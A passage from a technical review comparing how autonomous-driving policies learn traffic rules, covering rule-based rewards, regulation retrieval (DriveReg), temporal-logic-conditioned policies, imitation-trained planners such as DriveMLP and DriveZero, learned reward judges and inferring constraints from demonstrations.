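| Dependence on the scorer | Slows to 10 m/s | Speeds up | Follows too closely |

Turning off the scorer shows whether a policy depends on it, as in the filter-removal tests, but a learned habit can be distinguished from the rule only in scenes where the two would lead to different actions.

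A third test changes the rule, for example from two seconds to three. A car that has the old rule in its network weights will keep to two seconds until someone retrains it. A car that depends on the filter adapts as soon as a programmer edits the filter, so dependence has an advantage here even though it looks like the worst of the three outcomes.

### Habits that earn full marks

Habits are a particular risk when all the rules favour the same cautious behaviour. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that driving rewards mostly cover basic rules, such as staying in the lane, obeying the speed limit and keeping a minimum distance. A slow car in the middle of its lane satisfies all of them. Habits may also explain some earlier results. Dagda and colleagues' policy seems to have learned to yield partly from rules about other things, and some of the cars Jaeger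 and colleagues observed collected reward by waiting at green lights.

Drivers can develop rule-like behaviour without any rules. The AI news site Synced (2020) described a simulation in which the drivers only had to reach their destinations quickly without crashing. They still tended to develop conventions similar to real road rules, especially when they perceived the road and other vehicles imperfectly. A low number of breaches is therefore weak evidence of a rule signal's effect unless the drivers are compared with others trained without it.

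### Forty cars and three rules

Talamini, Bartoli and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *On the Impact of the Rules on Autonomous Drive Learning*. They simulated 40 cars on a small network of 12 one-way road sections and 9 intersections without traffic lights. Each section was 100 units long and had one or two lanes. A single policy drove all the cars. For each car, it observed 11 numbers, including the car's speed, the distance to the next intersection or section, and the distance to the nearest car in its own lane and in each neighbouring lane, up to 50 units ahead. At each step, it could change the car's speed, its lane, both or neither.

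The reward for a car at speed v was

r = v/50 − (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃),

where 50 is the top speed and each b is 1 if the car breaks that rule and 0 otherwise. The three rules were:

- Intersections: drive no faster than 10 in an intersection or within 14 units of the end of a road section.
- Distance: leave enough room to stop before reaching the car ahead.
- Right lane: do not use another lane if the lane to the right is clear as far as the driver can see.

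The weights were all 1 for one group of drivers and all 0 for the other. Collisions had no separate penalty. A car that crashed was out of action for 20 of the 500 steps, and the simulator then either removed it or returned it to traffic. Talamini and colleagues repeated the training 20 times.

The drivers trained with rules drove more slowly, kept to more similar speeds, and collided less. Talamini and colleagues then tested policies from the version that returned crashed cars to traffic, with 10 to 80 cars on the road. As traffic increased, the number of collisions kept rising for policies trained without rules. It stayed much lower for those trained with rules, but the roads became congested, and above a certain number of cars, adding more no longer increased the total distance the cars covered.

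Talamini and colleagues point out that the drivers stayed safer after training, when they no longer received any reward. This result was almost certain because the policy never received the reward as an input. Once training has stopped, it drives the same way whether or not a program computes the reward.

### A distance rule that works as a speed limit

The distance rule may have done something other than what its description suggests. In the draft, Talamini and colleagues print the condition for a breach as

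d − 7 < 2av²,

where d is the distance to the car ahead, 7 is the length of a car and a is the braking deceleration, which is 2. When no car is in view, d is set to 50. The condition is then 43 < 4v², so a car breaks the rule at any speed above about 3.3, even on an empty road.

The usual formula for braking distance is v²/(2a), which is probably what they meant. With it, the limit on an empty road is about 13.1. The published version has the symbols in the same order as the draft, so the apparent mistake seems to have survived into print. The reward per step on an empty road, away from intersections and in the right lane, would be:

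| Speed | Rule as printed | Usual braking formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 13 | −0.74 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Under the rule as printed, the best choice is to drive very slowly. The simulation code may have used the correct formula, but even with that formula the best speed on an empty road is about a quarter of the maximum. The intersection rule also keeps speeds down, because a car that leaves one intersection at 10 and must slow to 10 again by 14 units before the next can reach only about 16.5 in between.

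Driving slowly everywhere would therefore have satisfied two of the three rules most of the time. It could also explain much of the slowdown, the similar speeds and some of the drop in collisions.

The congestion is evidence that the drivers learned more than this habit. If every car crawled at a fixed speed, twice as many cars would cover about twice the distance. But a driver who keeps a proper stopping distance has to slow down as the road fills up. When the spacing falls from 50 to 25 units, the highest permitted speed falls by about 35%, whichever formula is used, so twice as many cars cover only about 1.3 times the distance. The results fit this pattern, although queues at intersections could have a similar effect.

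Talamini and colleagues did not train a group with an ordinary speed limit instead of the three rules, so their results don't show how much of the safety gain came from driving slowly. They report speed, collisions and total reward, but not how often the drivers broke each rule. They suggest that penalties, unlike prohibitions, let a driver learn when to break a rule. For instance, a driver might overtake where the rules penalize it if that is the only way to avoid a crash. This is plausible, but they don't report how many such cases occurred, if any.

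### Looking for the rule inside the network

Researchers can also examine what a network represents internally. They often train a small model, called a probe, to predict a fact from the network's activations. If the probe can accurately predict whether a light is red, the network contains that information.

In the 40-car experiment, the distance to the car ahead was one of the inputs, so finding it inside the network with a probe would prove nothing. A more informative target would be the difference between that distance and the stopping distance, which the network would have to compute. If a probe recovered this difference more accurately from the drivers trained with rules than from the others, that would suggest that the rule signal taught them to compute it. Researchers would still have to change the activations and see whether the car brakes, because a network can contain information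 that it doesn't use.

In related work, Sudhakar and colleagues trained the traffic-light tokens in RedLight-VLA to predict the light's colour. Their result shows that a network can learn such a fact from labels, but not whether a penalty for running red lights would produce the same representation.

### New roads and different weather

A network trained with a formula may not work on a new road, even if the formula applies there unchanged. The tests with 10 to 80 cars varied the traffic but used the same roads the drivers had trained on. Every driver trained with rules also met only copies of itself. Talamini and colleagues did not test traffic that includes drivers who ignore the rules or take risks, and they leave that to future work.

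A few other experiments changed the surroundings. The policy that Li, Patel and Büskens trained on an oval still kept mostly to the right on a map with a crossroads, but a policy that had only learned to stay right would have done the same. How well Wang and colleagues' method generalised depended on the task. In new environments, their simulated robot did somewhat worse at visiting three regions, but its success rate fell by more than half when it had to keep returning to two regions.

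A change in weather can have the same effect as a change in rules. An evaluator that accounts for rain would require a longer gap on a wet road than on a dry one. But a policy trained only on dry roads has learned only the shorter gap, and no evaluator corrects it once it is driving. Training in the rain helps only if the policy can detect from its inputs that the road is wet. Dagda and colleagues' improvement on icy roads doesn't test this kind of transfer, because they trained and tested in the same simulator.

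The rules themselves can differ between countries. Huang and colleagues trained with a German rule against driving faster than vehicles in the lanes to the left. In Singapore, where people drive on the left, the equivalent rule would have to refer to lanes on the right. Developers moving a policy from Germany to Singapore would need to rewrite the evaluator, then retrain and retest the policy. UrbanDriver's low score in Singapore shows that driving skills may not transfer either, even when a policy is trained without a rule signal.

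### DriveReg: looking up the local law

An alternative is to keep the rules in documents and look them up while driving. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Driving with Regulation*, present a system called DriveReg that works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model describes the scene in the camera images and writes a search query.
2. A retrieval program finds the most similar paragraphs in the city's regulations, and then the most similar sentences within them.
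3. A language model, GPT-4o, selects the rules that apply and separates binding laws from safety advice.
4. The same model judges whether each possible action, such as turning left while slowing down, is legal and whether it is safe. The system keeps the actions that pass both checks.

The Boston documents include the city's traffic rules, state law, the Massachusetts driver's manual, twelve court cases and ten common driving norms. Cai and colleagues assembled similar collections for Los Angeles and Singapore.

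They tested the system on 500 labelled scenarios. Of these, 360 were written descriptions, 120 for each city, including 20 hard ones with local peculiarities or at least three applicable rules. The other 140 came from real drives. The table shows how often the system's judgement of an action matched the label:

| Test | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with retrieved rules | DriveReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legality, normal descriptions | 91% | 93% | 98% |
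| Legality, hard descriptions | 86% | 95% | 99% |
| Safety, normal descriptions | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| Safety, hard descriptions | 88% | 90% | 94% |
| Legality, real scenes in Boston | 86% | – | 94% |
| Legality, real scenes in Los Angeles | 91% | – | 95% |
| Legality, real scenes in Singapore | 84% | – | 91% |

The retrieved rules improved legality most in the hard cases, where they accounted for 9 of the 13 points gained. In the normal cases, they accounted for 2 of the 7 points gained, and the rest came from how DriveReg guides the model's reasoning.

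On the real scenes, GPT-4o on its own was better at judging safety than legality in all three cities. Cai and colleagues suggest that such models pick up general safety patterns, such as avoiding pedestrians, more easily than precise legal requirements. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may know more local law without looking it up.

In one example, DriveReg correctly rejected a right turn at a red light in Singapore, where the turn is illegal, although it is often legal in the United States. A policy that had learned the American rule through its reward might well make the turn, which would also cut across oncoming traffic because cars in Singapore drive on the left.

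This is close to a test with a changed rule, but both the scenes and the laws differ between cities. A better-controlled test would show the system the same scene with each city's documents in turn. If the judgement did not change when the law did, the model would be relying on what it learned in pretraining.

The accuracies also overstate how reliably the system judges whole scenes, because they apply to single actions. Before a left turn, the system has three options to judge. If errors were independent, an accuracy of 91% per action would leave at least one wrong judgement in about a quarter of such scenes. The real share may be lower, because errors in the same scene probably tend to occur together. Some of the mistakes came from perception, such as mistaking a solid lane marking for a broken one.

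DriveReg found every relevant rule in each of 20 hard scenarios from Boston, while a standard keyword search did so in 60% of cases. With only 20 scenarios, DriveReg's true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. Cai and colleagues also designed the written scenarios to cover the categories in the documents that DriveReg searches, and real traffic might produce situations that fit none of these categories.

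### Rules in documents or in network weights

DriveReg's main advantage is that a change in the law requires only a new document and no retraining. The system also cites the rules behind each judgement, so a person can check them.

However, DriveReg only chooses among a few broad actions, which another component has to carry out. A decision takes about two seconds with a written explanation and one second without. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 metres in one second, so this may be fast enough to decide on a lane change but not to brake for a child. A trained policy can react at every control step, because its response to the rule is already in the network. In Cai and colleagues' road test in Los Angeles, a human drove while the system ran on board without controlling the car, so the test shows that DriveReg can run on a real vehicle, but not how well a car would drive with it.

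### Policies that take the formula as input

A policy can also be trained to follow whatever formula it receives. In *LTL2Action*, Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) gave a learner a different LTL formula in every training episode. The learner received 1 if it satisfied the formula, −1 if it violated it and 0 otherwise. It had to use the formula to earn a high reward, because no single behavior would satisfy them all.

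The method updates the formula as the episode unfolds, which is called progression. "Go to red, then to green" becomes "go to green" once the learner has reached red. For "φ until ψ", the update is

prog(φ until ψ) = prog(ψ) ∨ (prog(φ) ∧ (φ until ψ)).

With the rule "do not cross the line until you have stopped", the formula stays the same while the car approaches the line, because the car has neither stopped nor crossed. If the car stops, the formula becomes true and the learner receives a reward of 1. If it crosses first, the formula becomes false and the reward is −1. The policy doesn't need to remember what has already happened, because the formula contains only what remains to be done.

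Vaezipoor and colleagues tested this mainly on a 7-by-7 grid with letters on some of its squares. The learner had to visit letters in a given order and, in some tasks, avoid others. There were over 970 million possible avoidance tasks, so it had never seen most of the formulas in the test. They also tested longer sequences than in training (up to six steps instead of three) and more parts to complete in parallel (three instead of two). The table shows the average reward on avoidance tasks:

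| Policy | Same kind of task as in training | Longer sequences | More parallel parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network with progression and pretraining | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Recurrent network with progression | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Recurrent network without progression | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 |
| One subgoal at a time | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The graph network, which processes the formula as a tree of operators, handled longer sequences without loss, but its reward fell to 0.64 with three parallel parts. Since a violation counts −1 and running out of time counts 0, it succeeded in 64% to 82% of those cases.

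This weakness matters for traffic, where several rules often apply at once, but it may come from how the learner was trained. On tasks without letters to avoid, the learner practised with up to four parallel parts and still averaged 0.99 with up to twelve.

### Planning ahead or one subgoal at a time

The last row of the table describes a simpler approach, which shows the learner which letters would bring it closer to satisfying the formula now, but not what comes afterwards. This can lead to dead ends. In a small example by Vaezipoor and colleagues, there are two rooms whose doors lock behind the learner. Both rooms contain a blue square, but only one also contains the red square that the learner has to visit next. A learner given only the blue square as its goal chooses the right room half the time. A car can make the same kind of mistake when it overtakes a lorry just before the exit it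 needs to take.

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) translates the formula into an automaton to plan further ahead. A search finds the different ways to satisfy the formula and writes each as a sequence of steps, with conditions to reach and to avoid. The policy trains on many such sequences. When it receives a new formula, it estimates the return of each possible sequence and follows the one with the highest estimate. For example, if the task is to reach green or yellow without touching blue, it can choose yellow when the path there is safer. Unlike LTL2Action, this method also covers goals that never end, such as visiting two regions repeatedly. Jackermeier and Abate report that it satisfied formulas more often and in fewer steps than earlier methods.

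However, their objective discounts every step so that the policy doesn't waste time, and they accept that this may slightly lower the probability of satisfying the formula. With a discount factor of 0.99, a plan that succeeds 90% of the time after 10 steps scores higher than one that succeeds 95% of the time after 20. This tradeoff is reasonable for a delivery robot, but not when the formula encodes a rule about pedestrians.

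*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) addresses a scaling problem in DeepLTL, which represents a condition by listing every combination of true predicates that satisfies it. The condition "a and not c" covers 4 combinations when there are four predicates but 262,144 when there are 20, which is not many predicates for a traffic scene. The newer method gives the network the short formula instead, so the network can apply what it has learned about a and about c to conditions that combine them.

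Researchers disagree about whether the policy itself needs to look ahead. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) trains a policy to reach individual subgoals while obeying safety constraints. In navigation-style environments, it reports better results on unseen formulas than the leading earlier methods. Which approach works better probably depends on how often an early choice rules out a later goal.

### New formulas, old vocabulary

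These policies come closest to passing the test with a changed rule, because a new formula changes their behaviour without retraining. But they depend on a program that determines which predicates are true at each moment, and Vaezipoor and colleagues assume it makes no errors. A false report that the car has stopped would do the same harm here as in the stop-sign reward machine.

The new formulas also have to use predicates from training. A policy trained with "gap of at least two seconds" and "light is red" may be able to follow a new rule that combines the two. But if a legislator changes two seconds to three, the new rule requires a predicate the policy has never seen. In LTL2Action's standard version, each predicate has its own arbitrary code, so the codes don't show that three seconds is similar to two but longer. Vaezipoor and colleagues had some early success with unseen predicates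 by describing predicates by their features, and Jackermeier and colleagues mention recent work on predicates with adjustable parameters. Without such an extension, these policies can have more trouble following a traffic rule after a single number changes than following a long new formula made of familiar predicates.

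## Rule signals compared with training on data alone

Policies that follow formulas can use only the predicates someone has defined, but a policy trained on demonstrations doesn't need them. If recorded drivers leave extra room beside an unsteady cyclist, or alternate where two lanes merge, the policy can copy them without anyone defining "unsteady" or writing a rule about alternating.

Demonstrations also show how to handle exceptions, such as yielding to an emergency vehicle, if the recorded driver handled them well. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rule-based reward may need separate terms and weights for such cases.

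A fleet of customers' cars can supply such recordings at little extra cost per hour. If drivers had to make way for an ambulance once every 10,000 hours, a fleet that recorded a million hours would capture about 100 cases, while nuPlan's 1,282 hours of driving would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one.

### Drivers who break the rules

Suppose four out of five recorded drivers follow the car ahead by 2.2 seconds and the fifth follows by 1.0 second, and the policy's input doesn't distinguish them. An imitation policy trained with a squared loss predicts the average, 1.96 seconds, so it breaks the two-second rule even though most of the drivers obey it.

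Recorded drivers break some rules more often than others. *DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, gives the human drivers in the NAVSIM test set 100 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying in the drivable area and time to collision. But these scores don't cover red lights and stop signs, and Jaeger and colleagues found that nuPlan's drivers regularly appear to run them.

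He and colleagues also report that replaying the human driver's own path scores 93.5 on an ordinary nuPlan test set and 86.0 on a set of hard scenes. Some breaches reduce a scene's score to zero, so at most 6.5% of the ordinary scenes and 14% of the hard ones can contain such a breach. Driving slightly too fast lowers the score far less, and following too closely is not scored directly. Measuring how often drivers do either requires checking the recordings against the formal rules one by one.

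### Rare events and growing errors

Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few violations or emergencies. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReward*, describe public driving datasets as mostly safe, ordinary driving. They added paths that ended in collisions or left the road, but still only a small share of their examples involved running a red light or crossing a solid line.

Sudden braking by the vehicle ahead is also rare in the logs, so He and colleagues script it in their simulator. Each vehicle in a corridor ahead of the car has a 3% chance of becoming a candidate for sudden braking. At each 0.2-second step, a candidate has a 5% chance of starting to brake to a standstill, so it typically brakes within a few seconds. The developer can train a policy on this as often as they like, but they need some reward other than closeness to a human path, because no human drove through the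 altered scene.

The third problem is that small errors add up. Canevaro and colleagues cite a classic bound on how much worse an imitating policy can do than its expert over T steps. If the policy's average error per step is ε in the states the expert visits, this gap is at most 2T²ε. For a learner that also gets corrections in the states it reaches itself, the bound is Tε, with ε now measured in those states. Over 15 seconds at ten decisions per second (T = 150), the first bound is 300 times the second for the same ε. These are worst cases, and real policies often do much better.

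Canevaro and colleagues added random noise to the steering and acceleration commands of two policies. With strong noise in reactive traffic, the score of Diffusion Planner, which was trained on recordings, fell from about 83 to nearly 40, even though half of its training examples started from artificially disturbed positions. The score of DriveMLP, which was trained in closed loop, stayed above 82.

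### DriveMLP: a reward for staying near the human

DriveMLP shows that closed-loop training doesn't require a reward built from traffic rules. It is a small network with 2.3 million parameters that receives exact positions of the road and other vehicles, and its reward at each step is

r = 0.7 · e^(−δ/(3κ)) + 0.3 · e^(−Δv/4).

Here δ is the distance between the car and the human driver's position at the same moment, κ is the distance the human covered in the last step, and Δv is the difference in speed in metres per second. A small constant added to κ prevents division by zero. If the human covered 10 metres and the car is 5 metres away from the human's position and 2 metres per second too slow, the reward is 0.77. If the human covered only 2 metres, the same errors give a reward of 0.49.

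This reward can teach a policy to stop at a red light without a predicate for red lights. While the human waits, κ is zero, so a car that has stopped a metre away gets almost nothing for position but the full 0.3 for speed. A car that drives on at 10 metres per second gets about 0.02. But if the human ran the light, a policy earns more by running it than by stopping.

The other vehicles repeat their recorded motion during training. If they reacted to the car, the human's path would no longer be a sensible target. A fully reactive simulator, which suits rule-based rewards, therefore does not suit this reward.

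The method also uses some rules. An episode ends with a penalty of 1 if the car leaves the drivable area, hits something or drives at more than twice the human's speed. Canevaro and colleagues say that these conditions only mark where the human path remains a valid guide and do not express preferences about driving. The first two still check behaviour against a stated rule. In reactive traffic, the score fell from 86.5 to 78.7 without the off-road condition and to 79.1 without the collision condition.

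Canevaro and colleagues trained the same network in four ways and tested it on nuPlan:

| Training method | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 53.6 | 32.4 |
| AIRL (learns a reward from the demonstrations) | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| BC-RL (alternates imitation and RL) | 77.2 | 78.1 |
| DriveMLP's method | 90.4 | 86.5 |

Both methods used the same network, but their data and compute were not fully matched. Plain imitation used a million scenarios from nuPlan, while the closed-loop method used about 270,000, each 15 seconds long. DriveMLP's method took 112 hours on one graphics processor, about 4.7 times as long as imitation.

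The 54-point lead over plain imitation in reactive traffic also exaggerates the value of closed-loop training, because the imitation baseline was weak. Other planners that learned from recordings score far higher. The best, Flow Planner, scores 90.4 in replayed traffic, the same as DriveMLP, and 83.3 in reactive traffic. When Canevaro and colleagues applied their method to the encoders of three established imitation planners, the scores in reactive traffic rose by 1.3, 5.3 and 3.3 points. These gains are a better estimate of what closed-loop training adds to a good imitation policy, although the researchers also had to change the planners' inputs and outputs.

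The comparison left out planners with rule-based rewards. The version of CaRL with a reward tuned to nuPlan scored 93.1 in reactive traffic, 6.6 points more than DriveMLP, but it trained on a billion samples, compared with 100 million steps for DriveMLP. The nuPlan score is also calculated from rules, which favours a policy whose reward contains the same rules.

### DriveZero: a rule-trained teacher and a camera-based student

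DriveZero uses rules in the first of two stages. A teacher policy called DriveRL learns by RL in simulation, with exact information about the scene and no human paths to imitate. Its reward contains:

- a penalty of 1 for a collision and about 2 for leaving the road, either of which ends the episode;
- a bonus of 0.5 for reaching a goal point;
- six scores between 0 and 1 for lane crossing, lane centre, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding, which the program multiplies together at each step and divides by the 110 steps of an episode.

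Without discounting, a perfect drive earns 1.5 points, a car that stops safely at once and stays there can earn up to 1, and a car that crashes halfway earns about −0.5. This reward passes Knox and colleagues' check that a crash should rank below staying parked. But driving still scores higher on average than staying parked once the car completes more than three 22-second drives per crash, which would be a terrible safety record.

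The training still uses human driving data. The scenes come from nuPlan recordings, and most of the goal points are places the human driver later reached, but the teacher has to find its own way there.

The table compares its nuPlan scores with those of policies that learned from human paths. "Human path replayed" moves the car exactly as the human drove.

| Planner | Ordinary scenes, replayed traffic | Ordinary scenes, reactive traffic | Hard scenes, replayed traffic | Hard scenes, reactive traffic |
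|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human path replayed | 93.5 | 80.3 | 86.0 | 68.8 |
| Flow Planner | 90.4 | 83.3 | 76.5 | 70.4 |
| DriveMLP | 90.4 | 86.5 | 76.7 | 74.5 |
| DriveRL | 95.2 | 94.3 | 90.0 | 89.2 |

DriveRL beats the recorded human path in all four columns, but the comparison is fair only in replayed traffic. In reactive traffic, the other cars behave differently from the recording, and the human path cannot adjust to them.

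DriveRL also trained on far more simulated steps than DriveMLP. Its published settings work out to about 52 billion steps, or roughly 330 years of driving, compared with 100 million for DriveMLP. DriveRL's training took about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. The scores therefore cannot show how much of DriveRL's lead comes from its reward.

In the second stage, a camera-based student learns to reproduce the teacher's paths. It proposes 64 paths for each scene, and training corrects only the one closest to the teacher's. A separate part of the network learns to predict the components of the PDM score and picks the path with the highest predicted total. He and colleagues compared three sets of target paths, with the same network and camera recordings:

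| Target paths for the student | PDM score |
|---|---|
| Human drivers | 93.92 |
| DriveRL | 93.61 |
| DriveRL, with additional goals | 94.41 |

This is the best-matched comparison of human and rule-trained examples among these studies, and the human paths did slightly better until the teacher supplied extra ones. For the last row, He and colleagues changed the destination in a scene and asked the teacher for a new path, such as a right turn where the human had driven straight on. A recording contains only the path the human drove. The rule-trained teacher's advantage here seems to come from producing examples on demand, not from producing better ones. The differences are small, though, and the table gives no error margins.

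All three students trained their path selection on the PDM score, so none learned from data alone. This probably helps explain why the full system does so well on that score. With a larger network, extra simulated scenes and the same kind of selection, it reached 95.3, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. Few passengers would consider this better driving, because the system beat humans by making more progress (92.5 against 87.5) while scoring lower on at-fault collisions (99.2 against 100) and time to collision (97.3 against 100).

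HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator built from real camera images, is a harder test. DriveZero scored 46.6 on it without training on the benchmark. DrivoR-Scale, which learned from human paths and used the same source of extra simulated scenes, scored 38.1. The two systems differ in their vision networks as well as their target paths, so the 8.5-point gap can't be attributed to the teacher alone.

DriveRL scored 99.6 out of 100 on traffic lights in the first stage of NAVSIM's second version, although its reward has no term for red lights. LTF, an older imitation policy, also scored 99.6, and every policy in the comparison scored above 99. The scores are so close that a high one is weak evidence of how a policy learned to handle lights.

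### DriveReward: a learned judge

Rule evaluators need the positions of lanes and other vehicles, which most recordings don't label. Chen and colleagues trained a billion-parameter vision-language model to score a path using the front-camera image, the car's state and the navigation command.

The model learned mostly from written rules. A program computed the five components of the PDM score for each training example and checked whether the path ended close to the human's on the left or right. A larger vision-language model scored only legality, giving a path 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise. The method is therefore mainly a way to apply existing rules to unlabelled images.

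On 5,000 test examples, the reward model agreed with the program on collisions in only 80.6% of cases and on the drivable area in 81.2%. Its agreement on legality was 97.6%, but most paths in the data are legal, so a model that called every path legal might also score well. The labels the reward model had to match were the larger model's judgements, which could be wrong.

Chen and colleagues then used the scores as RL rewards on Bench2Drive. All three RL versions started from the same SFT policy:

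| Reward | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| Learned PDM score | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Rule-based PDM score | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Rule-based PDM score plus learned command and legality scores | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

This comparison isolates the effect of the reward's source better than the nuPlan results do, because the starting policy and benchmark are the same for both rewards. The learned reward achieved about three quarters of the rule-based reward's improvement in driving score, although the model had never trained on CARLA images. On NAVSIM, it achieved only about half. Rules remain the better choice where a program can compute them, but the learned reward could be useful for recordings without maps or labelled vehicles. The experiment did not include a reward for staying close to the human's driving, so it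 does not test RL on demonstrations alone.

The best result came from combining both sources. The combined reward is

R = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C + 2·CF + 2·LG) / 16,

where CF is the command score, LG is the legality score and the other terms are those of the PDM score. Running a red light reduces LG from 1 to 0, which costs at most 2/16, or 0.125. If running the light raises the progress score EP by more than 0.4, the reward goes up. A designer who wants the policy to treat red lights as binding should multiply by LG instead of adding it.

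### Inferring the rule from demonstrations

Instead of choosing between rules and data, a developer can try to recover the rules from the data. Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, do this for temporal logic. The learner knows the task reward but not the constraint that the demonstrators were obeying. It alternates between two steps:

1. A genetic algorithm combines and mutates formulas. It looks for one that every demonstration satisfies and that as many as possible of the learner's own earlier attempts violate.
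2. Constrained RL trains a new policy to earn as much reward as possible while satisfying that formula.

If the new policy takes a shortcut that no demonstrator took, the next formula tends to forbid it. Suppose the demonstrators all stop at a line even though stopping delays them. A learner that drives straight through earns more reward, and the difference between its drives and theirs suggests that the missing rule is to stop at the line.

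Cho and colleagues tested the method on a simulated point robot, a roller that wipes a surface, and a gripper that inserts a peg into a shallow hole, with 20 or 100 demonstrations per task. In one navigation task, the true rule was to stay more than 0.2 units from red regions at all times, and more than 0.25 from blue ones until the robot came within 0.08 of a green one. The method found a rule with the same structure and thresholds of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081.

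To test the formulas in new settings, Cho and colleagues trained new policies with them and checked the resulting movements against the true rule. They first selected movements that satisfied the inferred formula, so that failures of the new policy would not count against it. For four example formulas, the share that broke the true rule was:

| Task | Broke the true rule |
|---|---|
| Avoid red, and avoid blue until green | 1.3% |
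| Visit red, green and blue in order | 18.5% |
| Wipe with enough pressure between two points | 0% |
| Insert the peg while keeping contact | 11.2% |

Without that selection, the violation rate in new peg tasks rose to 63.3%. Much of the difference probably comes from the RL step, which penalizes violations instead of forbidding them. Most of the violations were small, and the methods Cho and colleagues compared against broke the rule in more than 85.9% of cases in almost every new setting. But a correct formula is of limited use if the policy trained on it breaks the rule in most attempts.

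The peg rule also transferred to a real robot arm. The demonstrations had holes tilted by up to 10 degrees, and the arm inserted the peg into holes tilted by 25, 60 and 90 degrees. The rule stayed the same, but the policy needed about four hours of new training for each hole.

The method would be harder to apply to road traffic. It rejects any formula that even one demonstration breaks, which is reasonable if the experts never err. Suppose 99 drivers keep a gap of at least two seconds and one keeps a gap of 0.8 seconds. The two-second rule scores zero, and the strictest gap rule the method can accept is 0.8 seconds. With enough recorded drivers, the learned rule would reflect the behaviour of the worst one. Cho and colleagues also gave the learner the measurements that appear in the true rule, but nobody can be sure in advance which measurements a tacit driving convention depends on.

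### What each approach costs

Rule signals take the most work to set up, because someone has to formalise and weight every rule. DriveMLP's reward has only three settings, which all encourage the same behaviour, so their exact values matter little. When Canevaro and colleagues set two of them to 1 and removed the third, the score in reactive traffic fell only from 86.5 to 85.9. But DriveMLP needs good recordings for every kind of situation, and its training time doesn't include the work of collecting them.

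A rough hand-written program can sometimes replace recordings. In *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) consider a car boxed in by two slow vehicles, which must slow down and move into the gap behind the neighbouring vehicle before it can pass. Their reward for speed rises from zero at 5 metres per second to its maximum at 15, so a learner that slows down loses reward before it can discover the benefit. They wrote a simple lane-change controller to demonstrate the manoeuvre, added its drives to the training data and encouraged the policy to imitate it early in training. Their scenario had no faster cars approaching from behind, so they set the controller's check for them to "safe" and avoided the kind of case that takes up much of the work of writing a rule.

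Learning from recordings usually takes less computing than reinforcement learning from scratch, though not always. DriveMLP needed 112 hours on one modest graphics processor, while Diffusion Planner, which learns only from recordings, took about 240 hours on a much faster one. DriveRL needed about 2,000 processor-hours. A trained policy's speed depends on its design, not its reward. DriveMLP takes 2.8 milliseconds per decision, compared with 42 for Flow Planner.

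Rule-trained policies tend to make faster progress but give a rougher ride. On Bench2Drive, all three of Chen and colleagues' rewards cut the comfort score by more than half. In the first stage of NAVSIM's hard test, DriveRL scored 18.2 on a comfort measure that compares successive plans, while LTF scored 79.1, though LTF's total score was still less than half of DriveRL's. All of these rewards include comfort, but a pass mark or a small weight provides little incentive for smoother driving than the limit requires.

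Driving like a human matters because other road users have to predict what the car will do. A policy trained to stay close to human paths learns to do this, while one trained on a rule-based reward may develop its own style. In some scenes that He and colleagues show, the human driver hesitated or stayed stopped although the road ahead was clear, and DriveZero drove on. The human may have been inattentive or may have been letting somebody cross, but the benchmark rewards driving on in either case. They also mention SPICED, a 2026 method in which policies learn mainly by driving among copies of themselves, and a small amount of human data steers them towards human conventions. Combining the two sources may take less work than writing the conventions down.

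A rule-based reward is easier to audit than a collection of recordings. An inspector can read the reward and see, for example, that DriveRL's has no term for red lights. To find out what a policy could learn about red lights from a million recorded scenarios, the inspector needs a program that searches them for red lights, and such a program already contains most of a rule evaluator. But reading the reward doesn't show what the policy actually learned. That requires running a rule evaluator on the policy's own driving, which works equally well for a policy trained on recordings.

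### Vehicles on public roads

In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened inquiries into traffic-law violations by Tesla cars using the company's driver assistance and into Waymo robotaxis that passed stopped school buses. It is unclear how far the two ways of training account for these cases. Tesla has described its system as a neural network that learns from its fleet's driving. Researchers at Waymo have published a method that alternates imitation with RL on safety-related rewards, and this method is the basis of the BC-RL row in DriveMLP's comparison. Neither a general description nor a research paper shows how much of a deployed car's behaviour comes from recordings, rule scores or checks that run while it drives.

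A violation can also have causes unrelated to the training signal. A car that passes a stopped school bus may have failed to detect the flashing lights, predicted that the bus was about to leave, or applied the wrong state's rule for a divided road. More demonstrations might fix the detection failure, and correcting the rule might fix the last error. Outsiders who see only a video usually can't tell which of these happened.

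Counts of violations are also inconclusive without the number of opportunities to commit them. If one fleet illegally passes 20 of the 20,000 stopped buses it meets and another passes 5 of 1,000, the first has more violations but one fifth the violation rate. The two companies' cars also differ in sensors, maps and operating areas, and a Tesla driver supervising the system may prevent a violation that would otherwise have been counted.

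Xiaomi's team has put DriveRL on its own small fleet, where sensors and mapping software supply the information that the simulator used to provide. This version was trained on the company's own traffic recordings, with copies of itself driving some of the surrounding vehicles. He et al. report that it controlled a car on a crowded urban road, with a video as evidence. The drive shows that a policy trained on rule-based rewards can work outside simulation. Comparing it with imitation would require testing an imitation-trained policy in the same cars on the same roads and counting violations and driver interventions for both.
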